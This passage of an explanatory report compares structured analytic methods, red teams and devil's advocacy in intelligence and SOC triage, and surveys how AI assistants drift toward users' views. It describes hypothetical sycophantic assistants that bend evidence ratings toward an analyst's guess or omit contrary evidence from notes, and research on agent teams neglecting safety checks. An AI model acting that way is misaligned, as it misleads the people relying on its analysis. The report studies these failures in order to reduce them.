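The most detailed trial involved 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive half a day's training in ACH and use it on a problem. The other half used whatever approach they liked and received the training afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written working, while Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities they gave.

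The problem concerned a man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts learned 12 facts about him and how common each was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 90 per cent of the Conda and Dengo but 10 per cent of the other two tribes. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

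Analysts needed both the facts and the tribes' sizes to find the most likely tribe. If the tribes had been equally common, the same calculation would have made Acanda the most likely answer, at 36 per cent compared with 33 per cent for Conda. An analyst who evaluated all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would therefore have picked Acanda, which was actually the least likely tribe, while one who looked only at the sizes would have picked Dengo.

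| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 with usable records |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

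Both groups did little better than the 25% success rate expected from guessing. A study with groups this small could easily miss a gain or loss of 20 percentage points, so the similar success rates do not prove that ACH has no effect. The difference in the use of base rates is much larger than chance would explain. ACH does not instruct people to consider base rates, and the training may have drawn attention away from them.

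Most of the ACH group did not fully follow the method. Only five followed the instruction to count contrary evidence alone, while 19 combined it with supporting evidence, as most of the control group did. This departure was arguably an improvement, since both kinds of evidence matter. But only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently, and nine reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices.

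ACH did help people recognise useful evidence. The analysts rated how useful each fact was, and Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of how much the fact should improve a guess. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. Yet analysts who judged usefulness better were more accurate about the tribes only in the control group. The researchers suggest that ACH makes analysts concentrate on one row at a time and gives them a poor rule for combining the rows afterwards.

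Probability judgements were also slightly less accurate with ACH, averaging 26 percentage points from the Bayesian answers compared with 21 for the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. Answering 25 per cent for every tribe would have given an error of only 13.5 points.

### Correcting and averaging judgements

Much of the error came from probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Mandel and colleagues corrected each analyst's answers afterwards by finding the closest set of figures that added up to 100. For answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which total 120, the method subtracts 5 from each. This correction reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers across analysts reduced it to 9, 61 per cent below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of two or three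 people.

That figure overstates the analysts' collective knowledge. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because random numbers average out to about 25 per cent for each tribe. That answer is off by 13.5 points, so replacing every analyst's answers with it would account for about two-thirds of the total improvement. The analysts' average was still more accurate than that, and as the groups grew, it also ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random answers.

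Averaging can therefore help when people's errors differ, and they don't have to change how they reason. A SOC could ask three analysts for separate probability estimates on a difficult case before they discuss it. If an agreeable assistant repeats each analyst's guess, the average stays about the same. If someone counts the assistant's answer as a fourth opinion, the view of the analyst who asked it is in effect counted twice. An assistant that gives all three analysts the same wrong answer would do more damage, because averaging cannot cancel an error that everyone shares.

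Some evidence comes from real intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues cite Stastny and Lehner's (2018) study of a classified US prediction market, which combined analysts' forecasts and showed them the result. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts made on the same questions by conventional means. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts' forecasts were generally too cautious, and that making them more extreme improved them. To know how far to adjust forecasts, an organisation would need records of past forecasts and outcomes. These are difficult to compile for attribution because the truth may never be known.

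### What defenders of ACH can reply

ACH still has supporters. A 2017 review by Coulthart called it effective and its evidence base highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the studies were small and their results equivocal. They also say they often encounter intelligence trainers who believe analysts have nothing to lose by using ACH.

Half a day may be too little training in ACH, and five of 25 people followed its central rule in the trial, so the trial arguably did not test whether the method works when people use it properly. An organisation deciding whether to teach ACH also needs to know whether people will use it properly. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The handbook of Britain's Ministry of Defence departs from the method by telling analysts to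 score how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

Another objection is that real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. The critics reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This is persuasive for the arithmetic, but less so for ACH's first step, listing the hypotheses. The 50 analysts were given all four tribes, so the study couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. A blank column headed "Iraq destroyed its weapons" might have prompted US agencies to consider that possibility before 2003. The tribe problem also gave analysts no initial favourite, so it was a better test of accuracy than of confirmation bias.

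The US government's guide to analytic methods recommends ACH for large amounts of data, so a 12-item problem does not test its recommended use. Cheikes and colleagues used 60 items and still found no benefit for experienced analysts, but their groups were very small.

The best argument for ACH may be that it leaves a record. A manager can look at a matrix and ask why a row is missing or why an item scored −1. Dhami and colleagues are sceptical, because inconsistent scoring makes it hard to find the source of an error. Still, the nine analysts whose conclusions contradicted their matrices left evidence of the contradiction. None of these trials measured whether reviewers catch more mistakes with a matrix to check.

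Even if these replies are reason enough not to reject ACH outright, other methods have better evidence for reducing bias. Dhami and colleagues cite experiments in which people discounted contrary evidence less after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. In another experiment they cite, a single session with a training game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. Karvetski and Mandel report that brief training in Bayesian reasoning also helped intelligence analysts. The share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53 per cent before the training to 83 per cent after it.

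### Where an assistant could help or distort ACH

An assistant could do some of the work that the analysts did badly, but several steps of ACH depend on judgements that a sycophantic assistant could shift towards the user's opinion.

An AI assistant could be most useful at the start, when the analyst needs hypotheses. For the login alert, it might suggest that the employee shared the password with a colleague or that the location database is wrong. If the prompt reveals that the analyst suspects travel, the assistant might instead offer alternatives so weak that travel is bound to seem the best explanation.

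An assistant could also split the favoured explanation into several versions. The 50 analysts gave "friendly" and "hostile" tribes a combined probability of about 100 per cent, but when they judged the four tribes separately, their answers totalled far more. Similarly, an assistant that lists a holiday, a business trip, a VPN and a faulty database could make a harmless explanation seem more probable than if it were listed as a single entry. The analyst would be less likely to make this mistake if the assistant checked that the probabilities added up to 100 per cent.

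Software can help more clearly with scoring the cells, because it can apply one fixed rule to every row, and fixed rules are easy to combine with base rates. But a language model that chooses each rating without a fixed rule may have the same weakness as the people in the battleship experiment, who mostly agreed on which way the evidence pointed but adjusted how strong they rated it.

A few small rating changes would be enough to reverse the result of the login matrix. Suppose the analyst says she thinks the employee is travelling. The assistant suggests that the unfamiliar device could be a new phone and raises the device's rating under travel from −1 to 0. It does the same for the empty calendar, because people forget to record trips. Travel now ties with the intruder hypothesis. The assistant then points out that a careful intruder would hide behind a VPN, and lowers the broadband address's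 rating under the intruder hypothesis from 0 to −1. Travel now wins, even though the assistant invented no evidence and gave a plausible reason for each change.

A reviewer could see those reasons in the matrix, but not that the assistant might have argued the other way if the analyst had suspected an attack. A paired-prompt test could reveal that.

Judging diagnostic value creates a similar risk. An assistant could rightly suggest removing the row for the correct password. But it could also wrongly call the unfamiliar device uninformative because "people change phones all the time". That would remove the strongest evidence against her guess, which has a likelihood ratio of 9.

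## Red teams and devil's advocates, human and artificial

An analyst filling in an ACH matrix can bias each rating towards her first guess, with or without an assistant's help, so intelligence agencies have also tried giving someone else the job of arguing against her. A red team is a group with this job. A devil's advocate is a single person or AI system that argues against the favoured view, sincerely or not.

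There is plenty of official guidance on how to use red teams and devil's advocates, but less evidence that they work. RAND, a US research organisation, found that the intelligence agencies were strongly promoting structured methods of analysis but had done little to assess whether these methods improved the results.

### What US agencies must do

Congress wrote alternative analysis into law in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq. It gave the new Director of National Intelligence the task of conducting this analysis, and noted in the law that it is commonly called "red team analysis" (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*).

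ODNI's directive on analytic standards requires written assessments to assess plausible alternatives, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects. It says analysts should discuss matters such as each alternative's assumptions and likelihood, and name future observations that would change that likelihood. They should also explain what would happen to the main judgement if its assumptions proved wrong.

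None of this requires a separate critic, so an analyst can comply by writing the alternatives herself, and she may write weak ones. If her objections are ignored or rejected, the directive allows her to complain in confidence to an independent ombuds, though she must normally try her own agency's procedures first.

### Four ways to challenge a judgement

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) and the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* describe the main procedures. The handbook is a teaching text from the US Army's school for red teamers and, according to its preface, is not official doctrine.

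In a key assumptions check, the group first writes the current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise the conclusion needs, including unstated ones. For each premise, they ask why it must be true, how confident they are in it, what could undermine it, and whether it used to be true but no longer is. They keep only the premises the conclusion cannot do without. If several remain, the army's handbook suggests drawing lines between those that depend on one another and questioning the one with the most lines first.

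Attributing the login from Portugal to travel assumes both that the employee is abroad and that the unfamiliar device is his. The analyst has probably thought about the trip but may never have noticed her assumption about the device.

Devil's advocacy goes further, because the critic has to build a case for the opposite view. In the handbook's method, the critic reverses the conclusion ("An intruder used this account, because...") and re-examines the existing evidence, particularly anything people ignored. The critic then looks for new evidence that supports the reversed claim, and finally for faulty or missing reasons in the original argument. This deliberately applies confirmation bias to the opposite conclusion. It can bring out facts that the analyst overlooked, but somebody else still has to weigh the two cases.

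Team A/Team B suits longer disputes, such as whether Lazarus attacked the Winter Olympics or somebody framed it. Each team builds the best case for one hypothesis, setting out its assumptions, evidence and logic. The teams then present their cases and answer each other before a jury of colleagues, who may ask for more research. When positions have hardened, the CIA's primer suggests making analysts argue the side they normally oppose.

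The technique takes its name from a 1976 exercise that many intelligence officers remember as a disaster. President Ford's intelligence advisory board wanted outsiders to compete with the government's analysts in assessing Soviet strategic forces. Two of the three outside teams, on missile accuracy and air defence, worked constructively and without publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet objectives, a much broader question. Its report, which somebody soon leaked, was in Marchio's description a long polemic meant to discredit the government team. Richards Heuer thought it unfortunate that trainers had named a useful form of debate after "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries". The WMD Commission later concluded more narrowly that contrarian groups must not simply take a harder line than everyone else.

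The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, in which a group imagines that a plan has already failed and each person spends several minutes alone writing down why. The leader then collects the reasons one at a time, without allowing criticism, and assigns someone to deal with each. In the army's handbook the exercise is meant for plans, but a SOC could adapt it to an alert by asking, "It is next month, and the Portugal login turns out to have been a thief. How did we miss it?" Analysts may find this easier to answer than "Are you wrong?" because they have to explain an error rather than admit one.

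### Independence, access, timing and a leader who listens

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes both advantages and drawbacks of outside red teams. Their members have no stake in the plan and may know things that the planners do not. But the planners may resent them or think them unqualified, the teams use up time and staff, and an unscrupulous boss can use them to do a "hatchet job" on work he dislikes.

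The team needs a sponsor who sets the question, gives it the authority to work and is prepared to act on its findings. Its leader has to secure access to the information it needs. The handbook gives six as the ideal size, with a mix of specialists and good analytical thinkers who do not know the subject. It also recommends forming a team for one problem over keeping a standing team for a range of tasks.

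A critic needs access to the evidence, but one who reads everything the analysts read may come to think as they do. US officials argued about this after the 1973 war because their own agencies had also failed to foresee it. On the day it began, a CIA bulletin reported that neither side seemed bent on starting hostilities. William Colby, the head of the CIA, asked his staff to find a way to build "an automatic challenge" into analysis. Richard Shryock, who led the reviews of past failures, wanted a critic without the specialists' preconceptions who did not read "every scrap of current intelligence". He thought the critic's different perspective would be more valuable than knowledge.

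Others doubted the whole idea. Some officials argued that role-playing pushes an advocate towards extreme positions, because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary assessment that the agencies had no grounds to believe. George Carver, a senior CIA official, conceded that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it rash to assume they always are. Some wanted the critic involved before anyone wrote a draft, while others preferred to wait until afterwards.

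In 1975, Colby's deputy proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision. According to the staff study behind the proposal, the political difficulty was that the schemes managers found most acceptable were the least likely to have a real impact.

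The UK Ministry of Defence now puts more weight on quick techniques that people can apply to their own work, because events often move too fast for a formal team. This is more realistic for triage, where an analyst may have 15 minutes per ticket, but it loses the independence of a separate team. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies tries to recover some of that independence in ordinary meetings. People write down their views before anyone speaks, the most junior person speaks first, and the leader can collect ideas anonymously so that rank does not decide which ones are considered.

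### Israel's review unit and October 2023

After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence set up a permanent unit to question its assessments, a reform that the United States only discussed. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit was in place on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

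The unit apparently did object. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by the television station Channel 12 that the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before the attack. Two were letters sent in late September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the political leadership. This account comes from the press, not an inquiry. The reported warning was that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, which might have meant something much smaller than an invasion.

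The unit was up against the army's assumption that Hamas was neither interested in a large-scale war nor preparing for one, according to a summary of an official inquiry reported in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Hamas used deception to reinforce that assumption. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, had learned as early as 2018 of a Hamas plan to invade but did not consider it a realistic threat, according to the agency's own investigation (Michigan Public, 2025).

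An official review published under Eyal Zamir, the Israeli chief of staff, concluded that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" before the Hamas invasion, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials found a plausible explanation for each sign that night, mainly that similar things had happened before without leading to war. Their predecessors had explained away the Egyptian build-up of 1973 in much the same way.

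DW reports that the army's inquiry also concluded that nobody had challenged the assessment of Hamas over many years, and that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" This seems to conflict with the unit's letters. Both accounts could be true if the unit left the assessment alone until the final weeks, or if its letters arrived and nobody discussed them. The difference matters for anyone copying the Israeli model, because the first would mean the unit needed to choose better which assessments to challenge, and the second that leaders needed to be required to reply.

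Junior staff also dissented. A study by IDA, a US research institute, quotes an email that a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit 8200 sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack. She warned that the Hamas plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Much red-team training aims to help junior people speak up, which this sergeant had already done.

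One disaster does not prove that the unit was useless. Nobody outside Israeli intelligence can count the assessments it corrected or the false alarms it raised. If it had warned of wars that never came, its September letters would have been weaker evidence than they look now. But the case shows that even a permanent office for dissent with direct access to the leadership does not guarantee that a favoured hypothesis is seriously tested. Similarly, the CIA set up its Red Cell, a small unit for unconventional analysis, within days of 11 September 2001, but US intelligence agencies still produced their mistaken estimate on Iraq a year later.

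### Assigned and sincere dissent

Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give some groups a critic and others none. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of such experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. People generally made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when no one challenged it. Results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate, much as in Team A/Team B.

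*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing an assigned devil's advocate, and varied what the groups knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than every version of the assigned role, including the one in which the group knew the advocate believed what he or she was arguing.

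In a related experiment, reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for their original view. The participants may have treated the objections as an exercise to get through, and come out better prepared to defend their position.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, since he compared an assigned critic with no critic and Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a real dissenter. The experiments in Schwenk's review also mostly scored decisions, while Nemeth's looked at the thoughts and solutions people produced. An assigned advocate is probably worth having when nobody disagrees, but if somebody already does, a manager would do better to hear that person out than to assign someone to play the critic.

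The participants in this kind of research also had little to lose by changing their minds. The Israeli officers dismissed the sergeant's warnings even though they came from a sincere dissenter who knew the subject.

### A language model as the objector

A language model would remove some of the practical obstacles. It can produce objections in seconds at any stage of a case, so even a triage analyst has time for them. Using one also doesn't require an analyst to risk a promotion by contradicting a superior, or a manager to spare six people for a red team.

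Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups of people made decisions with advice from a separate AI model, while a language model argued against either that advice or the group's majority opinion. Arguing against the AI's advice showed some promise in helping groups rely on it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The objections usually did not make the task feel like much more work. These results are encouraging for efforts to reduce automation bias, but they are less informative about sycophancy, because in the more successful version the language model criticised another model's advice rather than the user's own idea.

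Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle came closer to that, because one of their chatbots had to challenge the user's own guess. That chatbot probably helped people more than the unmodified one did, but random examples helped even more.

#### Objecting on request

A model that objects because the user asked it to is still following the user's direction. Suppose the analyst tells the assistant to attack the travel explanation, and it points to the unfamiliar device. If she had told it to attack the intrusion explanation, it might have pointed out that people buy new phones before going on holiday. She can't learn from either reply what the assistant would have concluded if she had just shown it the logs.

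If the assistant objects every time, its objecting tells her no more than agreement from an assistant that always agrees.

An assistant told to object is more useful if it may also concede. In another invented example, the assistant is told to argue against an analyst's verdicts but may concede if it finds no good case. It objects to 90 per cent of her wrong verdicts and 60 per cent of her right ones. Of 1,000 alerts that she thinks harmless, 700 are harmless and 300 are attacks. The assistant objects 690 times, and she is right in 420 of those cases, so an objection should lower her confidence only from 70 to 61 per cent. It concedes 310 times, and she is right in 280 of those cases, so a concession should raise her confidence to 90 per cent. The rare reply is therefore the one to take seriously, whether it is agreement from a contrarian assistant or disagreement from an agreeable one.

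These figures cover only the fact that someone objected, and the content of the objection can be much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, "This device is not one of his" has a likelihood ratio of 9, whoever points it out and for whatever reason. The CIA officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Medusa rocket was a good one whether or not the officer was sincere or doubted the centrifuge theory. An artificial advocate is therefore most useful when it names a fact that the analyst can check, and least useful when it offers a general argument that she might be wrong.

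#### Why the analyst may not listen

Objections from a machine are easy to dismiss. An analyst who asked for them can attribute them to her instruction, as people in Nemeth's experiments could attribute an assigned advocate's objections to the role. She may also think the assistant is biased, as participants did when Rathje and colleagues' chatbot challenged them. If the assistant must object on every alert, and most alerts are harmless, a SOC analyst will soon have good reason to skim the objections.

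If a sycophantic model has picked up that she favours travel, it might also raise objections that she can easily answer, such as the chance that somebody guessed the password, and leave out the device. Having answered a devil's advocate, she might then feel surer than before. No experiment described here tested for this combination, but researchers have separately found that a model can select facts to suit the user and that a staged objection tends to strengthen the original view.

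A second model isn't necessarily independent either. If the analyst copies her draft note into another assistant and asks for criticism, the new assistant starts with her conclusion and her choice of evidence. It can't take into account a log she left out. An assistant that reads the alert before she has stated a view would come closer to the outsider Shryock wanted.

### Debate and critique among models

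Another approach is to have models debate while a person judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two models a story and had them defend opposite answers to a question about it. The judges could read only the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. An analyst who relies on an assistant to read the logs is in a similar position to these judges.

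That comparison favors debate, since almost any information should be better than none. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used a harder one in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with weaker models instead of humans as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. So a debate might help an analyst mainly when they have not seen the logs.

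Debate also assumes that one side is right. If one model argues that the user is on holiday and the other that the password was stolen, but the location database is wrong, the better debater will still win with a false explanation. Logs are harder to judge than stories because an intruder may have deleted the line that would settle the question.

When models debate to reach a shared answer, the results depend on how readily they concede. In *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024), Smit and colleagues found that such debates did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. Adjusting how much the models agreed with one another could improve the results considerably, though making them disagree constantly is apparently no better than making them always agree.

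SOCs are also beginning to use groups of agents that divide up an investigation. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why such teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest. Letting agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

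The study concerned safe conduct rather than the accuracy of threat assessments, so it can't show that a named lead would have caught a stolen password. But the weakness it identified could easily arise in triage. One agent looks up the address, another summarises the session and a third drafts the note, and each could treat the unfamiliar device as somebody else's concern. Adding a fourth agent to criticise the note might not change that. If one agent were responsible for listing every unexplained fact before the alert closed, and one analyst were responsible for answering the list, it would at least be clear who had to deal with the device.

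## Changes to the assistant and to the way analysts use it

A devil's advocate challenges a view that somebody already holds. Changes to the assistant can help earlier, by making it less likely to adopt the analyst's view. Some only require the analyst to word a request differently, while others require new software or a retrained model.

### Asking instead of telling

The easiest change is to reword the request. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested such changes at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten statements, which varied in how certain they sounded, whether "I" or "the user" held the belief, and whether they affirmed or denied the claim.

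GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two of the three graded the replies for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. The score also rose with the user's certainty.

The researchers then compared ways of repairing a statement before the model answered it. Lower figures on their statistical scale mean less sycophancy.

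| What happened to the user's statement | Sycophancy estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The model answered "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model turned it into a question and passed on only the question | −0.55 |

The separate rewriter probably did best because the answering model never received the original statement. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did.

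These were single messages about hobbies, relationships and health, with no right answers, so Dubois and colleagues could not check whether rewording kept the replies accurate. Most scores were also low from the start, with a median of 1 out of 15.

An analyst who asks "Is this travel?" instead of saying "I think this is travel" should get a less agreeable answer, but a more open question, such as "What could explain this sign-in?", avoids suggesting any explanation. Adding a question after an opinion is likely to help less than replacing the opinion, since Parikh found that models answering a neutral question agreed more when the user had just announced a settled choice. Automatic rewriting requires an extra call to a model, and a poor rewrite might also delete a fact, such as a phone call to the employee's manager.

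### Telling the model not to be sycophantic

A direct instruction helped in that study, but it can also do very little or overcorrect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two older models 60 disputes between people such as roommates or neighbours. Each prompt contained both sides' full accounts. Only the order and labels changed, so each account was sometimes "my side" and sometimes "their side".

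GPT-4.1 favoured an account by 9.3 more in log-odds when it was the user's than when it was the other person's. A gap that size would make an otherwise undecided model side with the user 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, the gap became −5.9, which would make an undecided model side against the user about 95 per cent of the time. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B started with a gap of 16.1 and stayed above 11 under every instruction tested.

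Newer models may follow such instructions better. Overcorrecting would still be a bad trade-off in a SOC, because the assistant would raise a false alarm when an analyst correctly pointed out a holiday.

More specific instructions may work better. *SWAY* reports that telling models not to be sycophantic moderately reduced sycophancy and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. Christian and Mazor had less success asking models what they would have said if they had not known which side was the user's. Working through a definite alternative may be easier for a model than imagining that it doesn't know something, though the two studies also used different tasks.

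Instructions can also tell a model how to treat the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues, for example, tested an instruction to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". A SOC could add a line asking for the verdict the assistant would give if the analyst had suspected an attack. This line would make each reply longer, and the SOC would have to test it on its own model, since the same sentence can reduce bias in one model and reverse it in another.

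### Hiding the analyst's view

A model cannot defer to the user's opinion if it is not told what that opinion is, so Christian and Mazor put the same disputes to a fresh copy of each model, with the parties labelled "Person D" and "Person Q". They then showed the copy's answer to the model that had been told which side was the user's.

Both models usually accepted the blinded answer, and their sycophancy fell much further than under any instruction. Some sycophancy remained because they accepted the answer more often when it suited the user. GPT-4.1 accepted it in 83 per cent of cases when it suited the user and 76 per cent when it did not. A SOC could avoid this problem by showing the analyst the blinded verdict directly instead of letting the informed model summarise it.

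The software should also do the blinding itself. When the researchers let the models decide whether to consult a copy about a dispute, the models rarely did, and when they did, they often gave the copy too little information.

The copy also needs to go in a new conversation. In a related test on decisions such as loans and promotions, researchers left the original description in the conversation, added a version without the person's race and gender, and told the model to consider only that version. This removed the average bias towards particular groups, but it left GPT-4.1's individual answers further from those it gave without ever seeing race or gender than doing nothing would have.

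The invented agreeable assistant was right 89 per cent of the time when it did not copy the analyst, but it disagreed with her on only 120 of the 300 attacks that she thought were harmless. If it were blinded to her view, it would disagree on 267 of them. It would also wrongly dispute 78 of her 700 correct verdicts, up from 35.

Those figures assume that the assistant sees a fair selection of evidence and no stored profile of the analyst.

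### The login alert, asked in two ways

In the version with the leading question, the analyst pastes the sign-in record from Portugal into the assistant and writes, "Looks like he's on holiday. Anything that shows he's travelling?" The assistant replies that the sign-in fits a holiday, because the password was correct and the address belongs to a Portuguese home broadband provider. Both facts are true. She asks for a closing note, and the assistant writes one that mentions neither the unfamiliar device nor the empty calendar.

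In the blinded version, she first records "travel, 70 per cent" in a field that the assistant cannot read. The software then sends the assistant the alert, the sign-in record, the list of known devices, the calendar and the session activity, with a standard question: "What could explain this sign-in? Give the facts for and against each explanation, and the check that would best distinguish between them."

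The assistant replies that travel is the most likely explanation, at about 74 per cent, but that an intruder is possible, at about 23 per cent. (These are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gave earlier for this evidence.) It says that the device is new to the account and the calendar shows no trip, and suggests calling the manager.

In both versions, the assistant agrees with her that travel is the best explanation. In the second, she also learns that the chance of an attack is well above 5 per cent, the level at which she should escalate.

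### Training the model

Developers can reduce sycophancy in the model itself, which spares analysts the extra steps. One way is to score answers on several qualities during training instead of giving each a single score. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) used separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing too readily and being correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models trained this way. It fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user suggests an answer, a kind of pressure the training had not included.

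The main danger of training a model to withstand pushback is that it will also resist good evidence, as Ma and colleagues found when they trained small models only for that skill. They also tried teaching models to do both, using pairs of better and worse replies. In some pairs the better reply kept a correct answer under pressure, and in others it corrected a wrong answer after evidence was given.

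On questions about little-known people and things, joint training made Llama 3.1 8B give way 47 percentage points less often and correct its errors about 14 points more often when shown a reference note. But in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, joint training did not improve both skills. Many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why they are hard to separate.

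Developers of commercial models publish less detail about their methods, and their results may not carry over to security work. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier on conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate varies so much between kinds of personal advice that none of these figures is a good guide to how often Claude would be sycophantic about a login alert.

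### Who commits first

An analyst who reads the assistant's verdict before giving her own may defer to it because of automation bias, but if she shares hers first, the assistant may sycophantically agree with her.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The rest made a diagnosis first and pasted it into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, and then to compare the two.

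The AI's list of diagnoses was supposed to be independent, but when the AI had seen the doctor's answer, the list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases examined. When the AI had not seen the doctor's answer, its list included all three diagnoses that a doctor had made for the same case only 3 per cent of the time. The researchers compared just 29 cases from each group, and only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the difference is very large.

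Both groups still did better with the AI than doctors using only conventional resources, who scored 75 per cent. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent and those who committed first averaged 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

This counts against a simple rule that the human should always go first. The AI alone scored higher than unaided doctors, so the doctors it influenced usually benefited. But an analyst facing a new kind of attack might have a less reliable assistant, whose early reassurance could do more harm.

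Instead of choosing between the two orders, a SOC can have the analyst record her verdict, have the assistant produce its own without seeing hers, and then have the software reveal both. This arrangement deals with both kinds of influence Everett and colleagues describe, though the trial didn't test it. The record of both verdicts also helps keep the analyst from later remembering the assistant's idea as her own.

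### Reports that show the case against

A report template can require evidence both for and against the conclusion. This could have put the unfamiliar device in the closing note, but the assistant might still have left it out. Fixed fields for the device, location, calendar and downloads would make it harder for a sycophantic assistant to list only weak evidence against the conclusion.

The software should enforce the template. In 10 per cent of the cases where doctors answered first, the AI left out the comparison of views that its instructions required.

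Longer assessments may need a more detailed breakdown of the argument. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides documents into the parts of an argument identified by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, including the claim, the evidence for it, the assumption that connects them (the "warrant"), limits on the claim, and rebuttals. For the login, the claim might be that the employee is in Portugal, and the evidence that the address belongs to a home broadband provider there. The warrant is that people who connect through a home line are usually in that home, which would not hold for an intruder who had hijacked somebody's router.

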